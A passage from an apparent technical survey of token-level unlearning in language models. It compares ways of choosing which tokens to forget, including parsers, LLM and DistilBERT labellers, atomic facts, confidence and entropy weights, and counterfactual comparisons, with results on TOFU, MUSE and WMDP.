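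After the 1-billion-parameter model unlearned the 10% split, the answer words had an average probability of 0.539 with the noun mask and 0.647 with the entity mask. The noun mask removed more of them, probably because nouns include common words like "Waiter".

The entity mask did better on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Koh and colleagues compared versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that all kept about 35% accuracy on general knowledge. With the entity mask, accuracy was 28.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 36.5% on the biology questions, compared with 29.8% and 39.8% for uniform ascent. This may be because names carry more of the content in technical documents, and because these documents have no question-answer pairs in which the answer repeats words from the question.

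### A prompt and a guessing test

A labeller that reads the question can avoid marking names repeated from it. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to separate "unwanted words" from "general words" and applies a different loss to each group.

For TOFU, ChatGPT-4o picks out the unwanted words using a set of rules given in the prompt. The words must directly answer the question and be enough for a complete answer. The author's name counts only if the question asks for it. Words that only give context don't count, such as "father" and "mother" when the question is about the parents' occupations. Under these rules, the unwanted words are "Love Inspired" in the genre sentence and the two jobs in the Montenegro answer, as in the middle column of the first table.

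Zhou and colleagues tested whether the labels were stable by running the same prompt three times on TOFU's 1% split. They compared each pair of runs with the Jaccard index, the number of words that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The values were 0.87, 0.89 and 0.91. Two lists of 100 words that have 94 in common would score 0.89. So the prompt gives nearly the same labels each time, though it could also be repeating the same mistakes.

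The other labeller is DistilBERT, a small model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Zhou and colleagues give it the question and the answer, with one word of the answer hidden at a time. They label the hidden word general if DistilBERT's top prediction matches it, and unwanted otherwise. Unlike ChatGPT, DistilBERT gets no instruction about what should be forgotten.

The rule is simple enough to try by hand on the running examples, although one can only estimate what DistilBERT would guess.

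In the genre sentence, "of" and "the" should be easy to guess and "Inspired" should be hard, as intended. But a good guess for "predominantly" is "mostly", the word in the question, and because the guess has to match exactly, "predominantly" is classed as unwanted. The author's name should be easy because the question contains it, but DistilBERT fills each mask with one item from its vocabulary, which splits uncommon names into pieces. If one mask replaces the whole word, as Zhou and colleagues describe, DistilBERT can never restore such a name, even if the question contains it. The repeated name that caused trouble for spaCy could then be classed as unwanted again.

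The method makes mistakes in both directions on the Montenegro answer. "Respectable" is hard to guess but states nothing private, so it would probably be marked as unwanted. "Waiter" is a real target, but when only that word is hidden, DistilBERT can easily predict it from the adjacent "/Waitress". Hiding words one at a time leaves each half of a repeated fact predictable from the other half. "Optometrist" should be correctly marked as unwanted.

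In the software licence, the email address would count as unwanted and many grammatical words as general, but rarer legal terms such as "sublicense" could also count as unwanted. In the novel passage, DistilBERT would likely restore "had", "by" and "the" and miss words like "rain" and "key". The missed words would become targets, whereas the definition by meaning gave none. They are words that a small general-purpose model predicts poorly, and a reader wouldn't say that any of them states something unwanted.

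Zhou and colleagues compared the two labellers on TOFU's 5% split, using several forget losses. ChatGPT's labels gave consistently higher forget quality and preserved more utility with most of the losses. These results agree with the hand test. They used only DistilBERT for MUSE because its books exceed ChatGPT-4o's input limit.

They also added ChatGPT's labels to existing forget losses and say that this improved most of them, but some results are poor. On Llama 2 7B with a retain loss, the labels raised NPO's forget quality from 0.22 to 0.79 and left utility at 0.56. For gradient ascent, they raised utility from 0.43 to 0.61, but forget quality stayed at 0.01, which is a clear fail. On Llama 3.2 3B without a retain loss, the labels lowered NPO's forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02, so labels that look right to a reader can evidently still make a particular run worse. With a retain loss, they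 raised it from 0.22 to 0.71 but lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.44.

### Atomic facts

All of these labellers mark words, but a model can express one fact in many different words. Cong and colleagues therefore argue for selecting facts. They split an answer into *atomic facts*, small statements such as "father's profession = civil engineer", and link each fact to the words that express it.

They then define a *minimum sensitive set* of facts, $F^*$. Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer, and $V$ a verifier that returns 1 if an answer discloses nothing sensitive and 0 if it does. The set has to satisfy

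$$V(Q,\, A \setminus F^*) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V\big(Q,\, A \setminus (F^* \setminus \{f\})\big) = 0 \ \text{ for every } f \in F^*$$

Removing all the facts in $F^*$ makes the answer safe, and putting any one of them back makes it unsafe again. In the Montenegro answer, removing only the mother's job leaves the father's, so $F^*$ contains both jobs. The vague statement that both parents had respectable professions can stay.

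Cong and colleagues call $F^*$ the smallest such set, but the formula requires only that no member is superfluous. Suppose the same sentence appears in a news story with no question attached, and the verifier rejects text that pairs the name "Carmen Montenegro" with either job. Removing the name is enough to make the text safe, but removing both jobs and keeping the name also satisfies the formula. This ambiguity doesn't arise in TOFU, because the question already supplies the name and removing it from the answer hides nothing. For ordinary documents, somebody still has to decide whether to remove the subject's name or the facts about them.

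In practice, the method seems to rely on a prompt more than on a search through sets of facts. Cong and colleagues plan for two calls to an outside model per example. In the first, GPT-4o extracts the facts and marks separately whether each one answers the question and whether it is private. Only facts that answer the question become targets. This rule is narrower than the policy behind the 1,739 spans. In the second call, GPT-4o replaces the targets with something vaguer, so that a father who "is a civil engineer" now "works in a technical field". For questions that ask how or why, the whole explanation becomes the target. One TOFU answer describes how an author's identity influenced her work, and the edit leaves little except her name and the sentence structure.

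The model then trains to prefer the edited answer to the original, with a retain loss and extra weight on the marked spans. Cong and colleagues measure the result on TOFU's 10% split with two scores from 0 to 1. The forget rate measures how far the model suppresses the target knowledge, and the retain rate measures how much other knowledge it keeps. Before unlearning, the forget rate was 0.02 and the retain rate was 0.94.

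| Training | Forget rate | Retain rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a refusal to the original answer | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Prefer the answer with marked spans blanked out | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Full method | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Full method, no extra weight on marked spans | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Full method, marks moved to harmless text | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Blanking out the marked spans preserves much more than training the model to refuse. Rewriting the spans instead of blanking them out raises the forget rate by 0.08 and the retain rate by 0.06. Blanking and rewriting use the same labels, so these gains come from the replacement text.

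The bottom row, the most informative about labels, shows what happened when Cong and colleagues deliberately moved the marks to the wrong words. The forget rate fell from 0.89 to 0.78, and the retain rate didn't change. Their conclusion that the method needs labels in roughly the right place seems fair, but most of the forgetting still occurred with misplaced labels, and the result was slightly better than with no extra weight on any span. By their own account, misplaced marks leave the sensitive fact in the edited answer, so it's unclear why training a model to prefer that answer should make it forget the fact at all. Possibly, the original answer as a whole still counts as the worse of the pair, and the damage spreads to the fact along with everything else.

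Marking spans too widely did little harm. Extending each span by five tokens raised the forget rate to 0.93, though the relevance of answers to forget questions fell from 4.20 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. The method also tolerates some verifier errors. The verifier was right on 97 of 100 test cases, and when Cong and colleagues flipped a fifth of its decisions at random, the forget rate fell to 0.80.

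### Matching attributes that are already on file

If the company already has a list of the facts it must remove, it doesn't need a model to find them. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, work with models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark consists of invented people, each with a photograph and a profile of attributes such as name and occupation. Chen and colleagues search each forget answer for the person's attribute values and mark the words that match. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", the target is "Jasper Norwood".

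A match has to begin and end at word boundaries, so a short value can't match part of an unrelated longer word. The value also has to occur word for word, so if the profile lists "optometrist", the search would miss an answer that says "he tests people's eyesight". An example with no match has no target span and doesn't help suppress the answer, though it still helps teach the model to say that it doesn't know. The search uses all of the person's attributes, whichever one the question asks about, so a name repeated from the question would count as a target here too.

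When Qwen3-VL-8B had to unlearn 5% of the people, its multiple-choice accuracy on them fell from 61.7% to 5.0%, while its accuracy on the retained people rose slightly, from 59.8% to 62.3%. Some of the fall came from the model refusing to answer. When Chen and colleagues forced it to choose one of four options, it was right 15.8% of the time, against 64.2% before unlearning. When they removed the loss on the matched spans but kept the rest of the method, forced accuracy was 50.0%, so suppressing the spans clearly lowered accuracy more than learning to refuse did alone.

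The method worked less well on reworded questions with altered images, where ordinary multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%, although on a smaller model from the same family it fell from 49.2% to 7.5%. Chen and colleagues tested the method with and without the span loss, but not with the same loss on the whole answer, so the experiments also can't show how much the matching itself contributed.

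### Cost, privacy and what the requester meant

Labelling takes work that uniform unlearning avoids. Human labelling is the hardest to scale. Wang and colleagues drew their forget documents from a collection of 15,000, and their annotators marked 50. Software is much faster. Zhou and colleagues needed a few minutes to label TOFU with ChatGPT and a few hours to label MUSE with DistilBERT on their own server. Cong and colleagues point out that their two calls per example can run in parallel and only need to be made once. The extra work isn't a strong objection to labelling for a modest number of deletion requests, but it becomes more serious if the forget set is a large part of a training corpus.

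Privacy is a bigger problem for labels from an outside model. If a woman asks a company to remove her home address and the company pastes the document into another company's chatbot, it discloses her address again. Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT's web interface, which is harmless for data about invented authors, but they don't discuss what to do with real people's data. A company can avoid the problem by running spaCy, DistilBERT or an attribute search on its own machines, but the labels may be worse, as the comparison between DistilBERT and ChatGPT suggests.

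A language model that the company hosts itself might offer both privacy and good labels. Cong and colleagues have some indirect evidence that labelling doesn't require the strongest model. When they repeated their span extraction with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, it reproduced 1,628 of the 1,739 spans (93.6%). It is unclear what this agreement means, because they credit the original spans to two volunteers in one place and to the automatic pipeline in another. GPT-4.1-mini is also an outside model, so the test shows only that a cheaper labeller may be good enough, and doesn't show whether a self-hosted one would be.

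Labels can also be accurate but fail to match what the requester meant. Zhou and colleagues criticize an earlier method for this, because its classifier relied on keywords such as "college" instead of learning what the requester wanted to remove. Their own prompt also has a fixed policy of sparing the author's name unless the question asks for it. That suits somebody who wants to hide one fact, but not somebody who wants to be removed from the model entirely. A sentence or two of new instructions would change the prompt's policy, whereas DistilBERT's guessing test can't be adjusted this way. The requester could also mark the text directly, and the method of Wang and colleagues accepts spans chosen in advance.

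Even a requester who does this marks only the wording in one document. Cong and colleagues argue that a model may still reconstruct the fact from aliases, paraphrases or related details, so they work with facts instead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers may not work for hazardous knowledge of the kind in WMDP, because that knowledge is often spread across many words and no short list of them would contain it.

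## Targets scored by the model's confidence or uncertainty

A company could choose targets using the model's own predictions on the forget document, instead of labels from people, parsers or chatbots. These predictions take almost no extra compute, because the forget loss already requires the probability of every token. Several methods compute a token's weight from that probability or from the entropy of the full predicted distribution.

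A private fact is rare in the training data and the surrounding sentence doesn't reveal it, so it should be hard for the model to predict. But a company only needs to unlearn facts that the model has memorised, and those are easy to predict.

Models can be very confident about the target tokens before unlearning, but these tokens tend to be harder to predict than the text around them. The TOFU models of Koh and colleagues gave the answer words an average probability above 0.95 before unlearning. The largest GPT-Neo model that Wang and colleagues tested, also before unlearning, predicted 93.1% of all tokens correctly but only 82.5% of the sensitive ones. The gap was between 9.5 and 15 points on all five of their models.

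A confidence score can separate targets from general tokens only by comparing tokens with their neighbours, and the differences in confidence shrink as the model memorises a text more completely. If a model recites a passage from a novel perfectly, it gives almost every word a probability near 1, so ranking the words by confidence produces mostly noise.

### SeUL's low-probability rule

SeUL uses the first half of the argument. Wang and colleagues assume that private content is unlikely to be common knowledge, so the model has rarely seen it and gives it a low probability. Their rule selects the tokens

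$$\{\,x_t : \log p'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) < \alpha\,\}$$

where $p'$ is the probability under the original model. The threshold $\alpha$ is either a preset number or the average log-probability of the document's tokens. The formula printed for this average leaves out the division by the number of tokens, and the resulting rule would never select anything. Every log-probability is zero or negative, so no single one can be lower than the sum of them all.

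Suppose the model gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 in the genre sentence, "Inspired" 0.98 and each of the other ten words 0.99. The average log-probability is about −0.053, equivalent to a probability of 0.95. The rule selects "Love" and leaves out "Inspired", which is easy to predict after "Love". Wang and colleagues noticed that the middle of a word or phrase often has a higher probability than its edges, so they also select a token that sits between two selected ones. This step still leaves out "Inspired", because it comes last.

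The rule runs once, on the original model, and the mask stays the same throughout training. Even after the model has forgotten "Love", the loss keeps pushing down that token's probability as hard as gradient ascent would, until training ends.

### Selecting a token and stopping in time

*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of weights, which it calls importance and saturation. Weights based on importance pick out the tokens that carry the target, while weights based on saturation stop the loss from pushing on tokens that the model has already forgotten. SeUL's mask accounts only for importance. NPO accounts only for saturation, and it weights a whole answer at once.

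To compare the two, Yang and colleagues labelled the tokens of TOFU by hand. Four members of the team reviewed each example, and a token counted as important if at least half of them agreed. Their importance weight was 0.7 for important tokens and 0.3 for the rest. Their saturation weight ignored the labels and used the model's current confidence $p$:

$$w = \frac{p}{p+1}$$

This is 0.5 when the model's confidence in a token is 1, 0.09 when its confidence is 0.1, and close to zero for a forgotten token.

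On TOFU's 1% split with Llama 2 7B, importance weights left an extraction strength of 0.408 on the retained authors and 0.092 on the forgotten ones. Saturation weights left 0.386 and 0.057. Multiplying the two weights, with the labels softened to 0.6 and 0.4, gave 0.428 and 0.065. Yang and colleagues write that saturation preserves more and importance removes more, but the results for both this model and the smaller Phi-1.5 show the opposite. The combination preserved the most on both models, but saturation alone removed more.

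This result does not settle how well hand labels work, because a general token still received 43% of the penalty of an important one. The importance weights were therefore closer to uniform weights than to a mask.

Hand labels are too expensive for ordinary use, so Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute in the model's predictions. They ranked the tokens of each answer by probability throughout training and found that the important ones more often ranked near the bottom. They therefore proposed giving low-confidence tokens a high weight to approximate importance, and giving high-confidence tokens a high weight as a form of saturation. These two weightings are opposites, which is the conflict described at the start of this section.

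### The weights built on confidence

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* introduced two saturation weights. The first, *weighted gradient ascent* or WGA, raises the current confidence to a power:

$$w^{\text{WGA}} = p^{\,b}$$

With $b = 5$, a token at a confidence of 0.99 has a weight of 0.95, and one at 0.5 has a weight of 0.03. The second, *token-wise NPO* or TNPO, applies NPO's multiplier to each token separately, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's confidence before unlearning:

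$$w^{\text{TNPO}} = \frac{2\,p^{\,b}}{p^{\,b} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\,b}}$$

WGA weights each token by the model's current confidence in it, while TNPO's weight depends on how far that confidence has fallen since unlearning began. With $b=4$, any token whose confidence has halved gets a TNPO weight of 0.12, whether it fell from 0.99 or from 0.5. Like NPO's multiplier, every TNPO weight starts at 1, so the method begins as plain gradient ascent. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) criticizes NPO because its multipliers cluster around 1 in the first pass through the data, and warns that the model may lose a lot of utility before they fall.

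Yang and colleagues supply the other two weights. *Imp* is the stand-in for importance, and *SatImp* combines it with WGA:

$$w^{\text{Imp}} = 1-p, \qquad w^{\text{SatImp}} = p^{\,b_1}(1-p)^{\,b_2}$$

Their version of Imp also has an exponent, which Koh and colleagues set to 1. SatImp gives small weights to tokens the model predicts with near certainty and to tokens it has forgotten. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $b_1/p = b_2/(1-p)$, so the weight peaks at $p = b_1/(b_1+b_2)$. Yang and colleagues use $b_1=5$ and $b_2=1$ on TOFU, which puts the peak at 5/6, or about 0.83.

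Koh and colleagues print a different formula for SatImp, $p^{\alpha}(1-p^{\alpha})$, with the exponent inside the bracket as well. This weight is largest when $p^{\alpha} = 1/2$, so it peaks at $p = 2^{-1/\alpha}$, or 0.87 for $\alpha=5$. They give the peak as $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or 0.83, which is correct for the original formula. The printed version may therefore just be a slip, although it's unclear which formula they ran. The difference probably matters little for their results, because the two curves have similar shapes and Koh and colleagues tuned a separate multiplier on the forget loss, which would absorb the difference in height.

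The loss's push on a token is the token's weight multiplied by $1-p$, the push from unweighted gradient ascent, so none of these weights alone shows how hard the loss pushes.

| Confidence | Gradient ascent | WGA ($b=5$) | Imp | SatImp (5 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.008 |
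| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.000 |

WGA gives the most weight to the tokens the model is surest of, which on TOFU means words like "of" and names copied from the question. Its weights rank target tokens worse than guessing would. The push on a token, however, peaks at a confidence of 0.83, where it is seven times as strong as at 0.99. This curve matches SatImp's weight curve, but WGA produces it without an importance term. A near-certain "of" therefore receives little push, while a target at 0.9 or 0.8 receives a good deal until the model has begun to forget it. This may be why WGA performs respectably, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still includes it among its baselines.

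Imp has the opposite problem, because its updates get larger as the model forgets and the method has no mechanism to stop this. It does avoid near-certain tokens more strictly than gradient ascent does.

In Yang and colleagues' tests with a retain loss, SatImp preserved knowledge slightly better than WGA. On the 10% split with Llama 2 7B, extraction strength on the retained authors fell from 0.853 before unlearning to 0.667 with SatImp, 0.647 with WGA and 0.642 with NPO. On the forgotten authors, it fell from 0.861 to 0.015 with SatImp, 0.003 with WGA and 0.095 with NPO. Yet SatImp's TOFU forget quality was $2.5\times10^{-18}$, no better than the $4.5\times10^{-18}$ of the model before unlearning. Yang and colleagues consider forget quality a poor measure, because a model that forgets more thoroughly than the retrained one also fails the test. Koh and colleagues, who tuned SatImp partly for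 forget quality, got about $7\times10^{-5}$ for the same model and split. That still fails the test but is more than thirteen orders of magnitude higher, so a single score for SatImp may reflect the tuning as much as the weight. Their model before unlearning also scored differently, so the tuning may not account for the whole gap.

### A forget loss with a resting point

In their comparison, Koh and colleagues treat every weight as a constant. At each step they compute $p^{b}$, freeze it and differentiate only $\log p$. Yüce and colleagues instead put the weight inside the loss and differentiate the whole expression:

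$$\ell_f = p^{\,b}\log p, \qquad \frac{d\ell_f}{dp} = p^{\,b-1}\,(1 + b\log p)$$

The loss reaches its minimum, $-1/(eb)$, at $p = e^{-1/b}$, where its derivative is zero. Gradient ascent has no such minimum. Lowering the exponent $b$ from 1 to 0.5 moves the minimum from −0.37, at a confidence of 0.37, to −0.74, at a confidence of 0.14, so a smaller exponent means stronger forgetting.

A frozen weight multiplies the gradient from gradient ascent by $p^{b}$, while the bounded loss multiplies it by $p^{b}(1+b\log p)$. The difference between these multipliers, both given in the table, is larger than it looks.

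| Confidence | $b=1$, frozen | $b=1$, inside the loss | $b=0.5$, frozen | $b=0.5$, inside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.22 | −0.11 |

A frozen weight slows the decline in a token's probability but never stops it. The bounded loss lowers the probability only to a certain point, and raises it again if it falls below that point. In a real run, the retain loss and neighbouring tokens also move the probability, so it won't settle exactly there.

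An exponent that works with frozen weights can be useless when the weights are differentiated as part of the loss. Koh and colleagues ran WGA with $b=7$ on the 10% split. With frozen weights, the one-billion-parameter model's average confidence in the answer words fell to 0.42. If the weights had been differentiated, the same exponent would have held each token at a confidence of 0.87, and the model would have forgotten hardly anything.

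A resting point of 0.37 is also close to the average probability that retrained TOFU models give the answer words, around 0.4, but that average covers very different words. A model that has never read about Carmen Montenegro's father should give "Optometrist" a far lower probability than 0.37, and it may give "Inspired" a higher one after "Love". For a home address, 0.37 could be dangerous, because if the remaining probability is spread over many alternatives, the true token is still the most likely one, and a model that always writes its top choice would still print the address.

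Yüce and colleagues use saturation only to prevent over-forgetting. They call it a poor guide to which tokens carry the target, and select those tokens with a separate learned score.

### Entropy weighting

Koh and colleagues argue that the confidence weights all share one blind spot, because they look only at the true token and ignore where the rest of the probability goes. Their method, *entropy-guided token weighting* or ETW, uses the entropy $H_t$ of the full prediction. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

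$$w_t^{\text{ETW}} = \frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

Their intuition is that a word like "the" often has no real competitor, while a name or an occupation has many. For a given confidence $p$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, entropy is lowest when a single rival takes all the remaining probability and highest when every other token shares it equally:

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p) \;\leq\; H_t \;\leq\; -p\log p-(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{V-1}$$

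Take two positions where the true token has a confidence of 0.5. At the first position, the other half falls on one alternative, and the entropy is 0.69. At the second, it is spread evenly over 1,000 alternatives:

$$H = -0.5\log 0.5 - 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{1000} = 0.35 + 3.80 = 4.15$$

Imp gives both positions a weight of 0.5. WGA and SatImp also weight them equally. If the answer contains only these two positions, ETW gives the first a weight of $2\times0.69/4.84 = 0.29$ and the second 1.71, six times as much.

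The second position is more likely to hold an occupation or a place name, but entropy measures how many continuations are plausible, not how much a word reveals. Suppose the fact to remove is whether somebody is married, and the answer depends on whether the next word is "is" or "isn't". With only two plausible continuations, the entropy can't exceed 0.69, however sensitive the fact is.

ETW is at its best in Koh and colleagues' genre sentence, where it puts nearly all its weight on "Love Inspired". The Montenegro answer shows a side effect, because ETW concentrates on the tokens that determine the answer and mostly leaves the rest alone. It highlights "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of the two occupations. Koh and colleagues describe these as the roots that carry the meaning. A simpler explanation is that few continuations are likely after "Opt", so entropy drops for the rest of the word.

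Entropy is close to zero when the model has memorised a fact. At a confidence of 0.999, it is at most about 0.02 with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. ETW can still distinguish between tokens in a memorised answer because the division in its formula makes each token's weight relative to the rest of the answer, as the measurements at the start of this section suggest it should be. If ten tokens of an answer have an entropy of 0.002 and one has 0.02, that one gets a weight of 5.5 and the others 0.55 each. Imp has no such rescaling in Koh and colleagues' comparison, so its weights shrink towards zero on a well-memorised answer. Some of ETW's advantage over Imp-like weights could therefore come from the rescaling, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

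ETW also divides the model's raw scores by an adjustable temperature $T$ before calculating entropy. A temperature above 1 flattens the predictions, which makes the weights more equal. With only two candidate tokens, $T=1.5$ lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.990 and multiplies the entropy by seven, while the entropy of a 50/50 prediction stays at 0.69. Koh and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the split. On the 1B and 3B models, it was 1.5 for the 10% split and 1.0 for the 1% split.

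### What happens to entropy as the model forgets

ETW recomputes its weights during training, so they change as the model forgets. In the second position of the worked example, pushing the true token's probability from 0.5 down to 0.1 raises the entropy from 4.15 to 6.54 if the freed probability also spreads evenly. The token's weight rises with the entropy, so the weighting speeds up unlearning instead of slowing it.

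But *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that lowering the target token's probability doesn't guarantee higher entropy, because the freed probability can move to one other token, such as a close synonym, instead of spreading across many. If it all moves to one token, entropy peaks at 0.69 when the target token's probability reaches 0.5, then falls to 0.33 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.01. ETW would then weaken the unlearning unintentionally, because the model has become confident in a different answer.

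Koh and colleagues tracked the weights at the third, seventh and tenth pass through the data. ETW's distribution changed little and ended close to the retrained model's, which suggests that runaway weights weren't a problem over ten passes, although the formula doesn't guarantee this for a longer run. WGA's and TNPO's distributions ended further from the retrained model's, with too many target tokens at low weights. This is weak evidence that those two methods failed, because saturation is supposed to lower the weights of forgotten tokens.

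In *ALTER*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) pose a more basic challenge by starting from the opposite premise. They found that the high-entropy tokens in the WMDP texts were mostly connectives such as "however" and "therefore", while the low-entropy tokens carried the technical content. Their method adds small trainable matrices to the model, with a shared matrix for high-entropy tokens and separate ones for low-entropy tokens, and directs the forgetting at the low-entropy tokens. They report that this division stayed stable when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on WMDP, with more than 87% of the high-entropy tokens remaining uncertain and more than 92% of the low-entropy ones remaining predictable.

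Both findings can be true because the texts differ. Entropy is high wherever a text could continue in many ways. A TOFU answer borrows most of its wording from the question, so the fact is usually the only part that could vary. In a technical article, a new sentence can open with dozens of different words, such as "however", while the later pieces of a long chemical name follow almost automatically from the first. We can therefore infer little from ETW's results on short answers about whether to penalise high-entropy or low-entropy tokens in a long document.

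### ETW on TOFU

Koh and colleagues compared ETW with gradient ascent, NPO and the other weights on three models. The table shows results for the 10% split, the hardest one. Forgetting is the negative logarithm of TOFU forget quality, and values below 1.3 pass. The other columns give the share of model utility lost, and lower is better in every column.

| Method | 1B: forgetting | 1B: utility lost | 3B: forgetting | 3B: utility lost | 7B: forgetting | 7B: utility lost |
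|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.64 | 4.3% | 4.74 | 4.4% | 6.17 | 1.3% |
| NPO | 1.03 | 6.6% | 1.11 | 4.3% | 0.33 | 6.3% |
| TNPO | 4.30 | 4.5% | 5.51 | 5.6% | 2.53 | 3.2% |
| WGA | 2.31 | 5.4% | 6.51 | 2.6% | 7.22 | 1.7% |
| SatImp | 2.87 | 5.3% | 8.96 | 3.2% | 4.16 | 2.5% |
| ETW | 0.49 | 3.5% | 0.33 | 3.7% | 2.00 | 1.8% |

The 1B and 3B models are Llama 3.2, and the 7B model is Llama 2. On the two smaller models, only ETW and NPO pass, and ETW does better than NPO on both measures. None of the confidence weights passes on any model.

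The 7B model is an exception to this pattern. NPO passes comfortably with a forgetting score of 0.33, while ETW fails with a score of 2.00, a p-value of 0.01. ETW loses much less utility, 1.8% against 6.3%, but a method can easily keep its utility if it hasn't forgotten enough. Gradient ascent, for example, loses even less utility and forgets far worse. NPO also does better on a combined score that multiplies the forgetting score by the utility loss, averaging 0.85 over the three splits against ETW's 1.87. Koh and colleagues nevertheless call ETW's performance on this combined score competitive at this size.

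On the 5% split, ETW passes on all three models, scoring 0.26 each time. NPO scores between 0.02 and 0.10, so it forgets better by this test. It also loses less utility on the 7B model, 2.6% against ETW's 4.3%. On the 3B model, ETW loses the least utility of any method that passes this split. Koh and colleagues say the same of the 1B model, but there SatImp also passes and loses 8.0%, slightly less than ETW's 8.3%.

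Tuning may have helped ETW a little. Koh and colleagues searched for the best forget-loss strength for every method, model and split. For ETW they also tuned the temperature, mainly to improve forget quality, but they kept the exponents in SatImp, TNPO and NPO at values from earlier papers. This difference in tuning probably doesn't explain the large gap between ETW and the confidence weights on the 3B model, but it could explain the gap between ETW and NPO on the 1B model.

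### How close the answer words come to a retrained model

Koh and colleagues didn't use the average probability of the answer words to choose their settings, so it makes a useful second check. After unlearning the 10% split, the averages were:

| Model | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | 0.985 |
| Retrained | 0.415 | 0.422 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.543 |
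| TNPO | 0.595 | 0.436 |
| WGA | 0.422 | 0.366 |
| SatImp | 0.499 | 0.362 |
| ETW | 0.415 | 0.471 |

On the 1B model, ETW matches the retrained model, but WGA is only 0.007 away. On the 3B model, ETW scores 0.471 and TNPO comes closest to the retrained model. ETW isn't the closest method on any of the three splits at that size, but it is never far off. It has the lowest average distance from the retrained model, at 9.0% of the retrained value, followed by gradient ascent at 15.9%.

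A model can have the right average and still reveal many of the facts. For example, the average would also be 0.415 if half of the answer words had a probability of 0.83 and the other half had zero. TNPO's 3B model has almost the right average but clearly fails on forgetting, with a score of 5.51. Conversely, on the 1% split of the 1B model, TNPO passes TOFU's test with a score of 0.12 even though the average probability of the answer words rose from 0.953 to 0.971.

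## Targets found by comparing predictions with and without the forget data

Confidence and entropy measure how hard a token is to predict, but they don't show why it is hard. A connective such as "however" is hard for any model to predict, while "Optometrist" is hard only for a model that hasn't read about Carmen Montenegro's father. Comparing the first model with a second that never saw the forget set can separate the two cases, because both would predict "however" about equally well, but the second would predict "Optometrist" much less well.

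On this view, a token is a target if the model predicts it differently because the forget set was in its training data. A natural measure is

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{full}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{retain}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ comes from the model before unlearning and $p_{\text{retain}}$ from the retrained model. If the two models give "Optometrist" probabilities of 0.96 and 0.02, $d_t$ is 3.9. If they give "of" 0.99 and 0.98, it is 0.01. The definition is counterfactual, since it refers to a training run that usually never happened. It also follows directly from the aim of matching the retrained model: where the two models already agree, unlearning has nothing to change.

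### A church tower and a home address

The counterfactual definition can target harmless facts and leave sensitive ones in the model. Suppose the forget set contains a parish newsletter that gives the height of the village church tower and the vicar's home address. The height is public and not sensitive, but no other document in the training data gives it, so the retrained model wouldn't know it and the number is a target. A reader would immediately mark the address for removal, but it isn't a target because the retrained model would learn it from a retained news article.

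Whether that is a mistake depends on the request. If the newsletter's publisher has withdrawn permission, the company should remove whatever the newsletter contributed, so the counterfactual definition fits. If the vicar has asked the company to remove the address, it needs a definition based on meaning, or it has to find the news article and add it to the forget set.

This definition handles two of the running examples well. The software licence appears in thousands of other documents, so its text isn't a target, but the email address above it is, unless the address also appears elsewhere. The novel passage has some targets under this definition, though it has none under a definition by meaning. Both models can predict "time" after "by the", but only the model trained on the novel should predict "rain" or "key".

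The definition requires the retrained model, which a company doesn't have. Every practical method therefore needs to replace one of the two models with a substitute that takes little compute to produce.

### The Harry Potter comparison

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. For every token in the books, they asked what a model that had never trained on them would predict. They couldn't train such a model, but they could easily do the opposite by training Llama 2 further on the books. The resulting *reinforced model* tends to continue any text as if it came from Harry Potter. Given "His best friends were", it answers with Ron and Hermione even if the prompt doesn't mention the books.

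Tokens whose scores rise under this extra training are presumably specific to the books. With $v$ for the raw scores that a model gives to all candidate tokens, Eldan and Russinovich estimate the missing model's scores as

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that rose in the reinforced model. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose that after "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", the baseline gives "Ron" a score of 10, "Hermione" 9 and "a" 7, and the reinforced model gives them 11, 10 and 7. The generic scores are then 5, 4 and 7, and "a" becomes the top prediction.

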